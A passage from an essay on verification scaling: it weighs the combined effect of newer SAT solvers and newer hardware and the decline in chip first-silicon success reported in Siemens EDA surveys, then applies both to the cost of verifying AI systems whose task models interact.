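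The averages also show that the two kinds of progress depend on each other. New hardware alone added 27 problems and new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138. More than half of that gain came from combining the two. MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where its two modern rivals both solved more. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it for modern hardware. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one.

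The experiment has limits that matter for model checking. Each solver ran on a single processor core and could use only 512 MB of memory, even on the computer with 128 GB, so the results leave out most of the hardware's progress in memory, which probabilistic tools usually run out of. Developers had often tuned their solvers on this set of problems, which may have favoured newer solvers. Fichte and colleagues also warn that other solvers and problems could give different results.

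If algorithms for probabilistic models improved as fast as chips, the two would each add 0.58 bits a year, or 1.15 bits together. That would add up to about 12 variables in ten years instead of six, and would roughly halve the waiting times for a model of fixed size. But it wouldn't help much with an environment that grows by 10% a year, because the largest one that verification could keep pace with would rise only from 5.8 bits to 11.5.

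A new method could break the trend. Decision diagrams raised the limit for regular models by about 46 bits within a few years, which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from earlier results with explicit search. AI-written proofs might have a similar effect on systems that have short proofs. Extrapolating the trend assumes that methods improve gradually, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of a breakthrough.

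### When chips became harder to verify

Chip design offers a longer record of how well verification keeps up as systems grow. According to Siemens EDA's *Industry Data and Surveys*, Wilson Research Group surveys engineers every two years for Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and verifying chips. One question is about first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version of a chip can go into production without a redesign.

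In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of participants working on integrated circuits reported such a success, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* puts the rate at 30% to 33% in earlier years. For most of two decades, better tools and methods kept the rate fairly stable as chips became larger and more complicated, so a forecast from those years would have missed the fall.

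Part of the fall may come from a change in the survey. Until 2022 its organisers recruited participants from industry mailing lists, and since 2024 they have used a commercial provider that screens people for relevant experience. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* therefore warns against comparing exact figures from before and after the change. An unusually large number of participants also skipped certain questions in 2024.

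The results for 2024 and 2026 are easier to compare because the two surveys recruited participants in similar ways. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports 604 participants, some of whom work on reprogrammable chips. Even if only 200 people answered the question each year, random sampling error would be about five percentage points for 2024 and three for 2026, so chance alone would be unlikely to produce a fall of more than nine points.

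The cause is less clear. Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens, rejects any single explanation, such as larger designs or a shortage of engineers. His article on the 2024 results, *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, says the decline was especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, such as carmakers. Their inexperience might explain some of the decline. Siemens EDA benefits if customers believe they need better verification tools, so independent figures would be more convincing.

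Foster thinks chips have changed in kind. They now combine many processors with software, and failures often come from how the parts work together. According to Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, a finished product can fail even when a block is correct and its formal properties pass. More effort hasn't prevented this. Verification already takes about half of project time, and most projects are behind schedule.

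Most chip verification relies on simulation rather than exhaustive proof, so the survey doesn't measure how many states a model checker can handle. But it points to a risk in verifying an AI system with a separate small model for each task. Suppose each of two tasks has a 30-bit model that a tool can check today. If the tasks can affect each other, the verifier needs a combined model of up to 60 bits, or about 10^18 states. If exhaustive checking can handle 10^11 states now, its capacity would reach that size in about 41 years at 1.49x growth a year, or about ten years at 5x.
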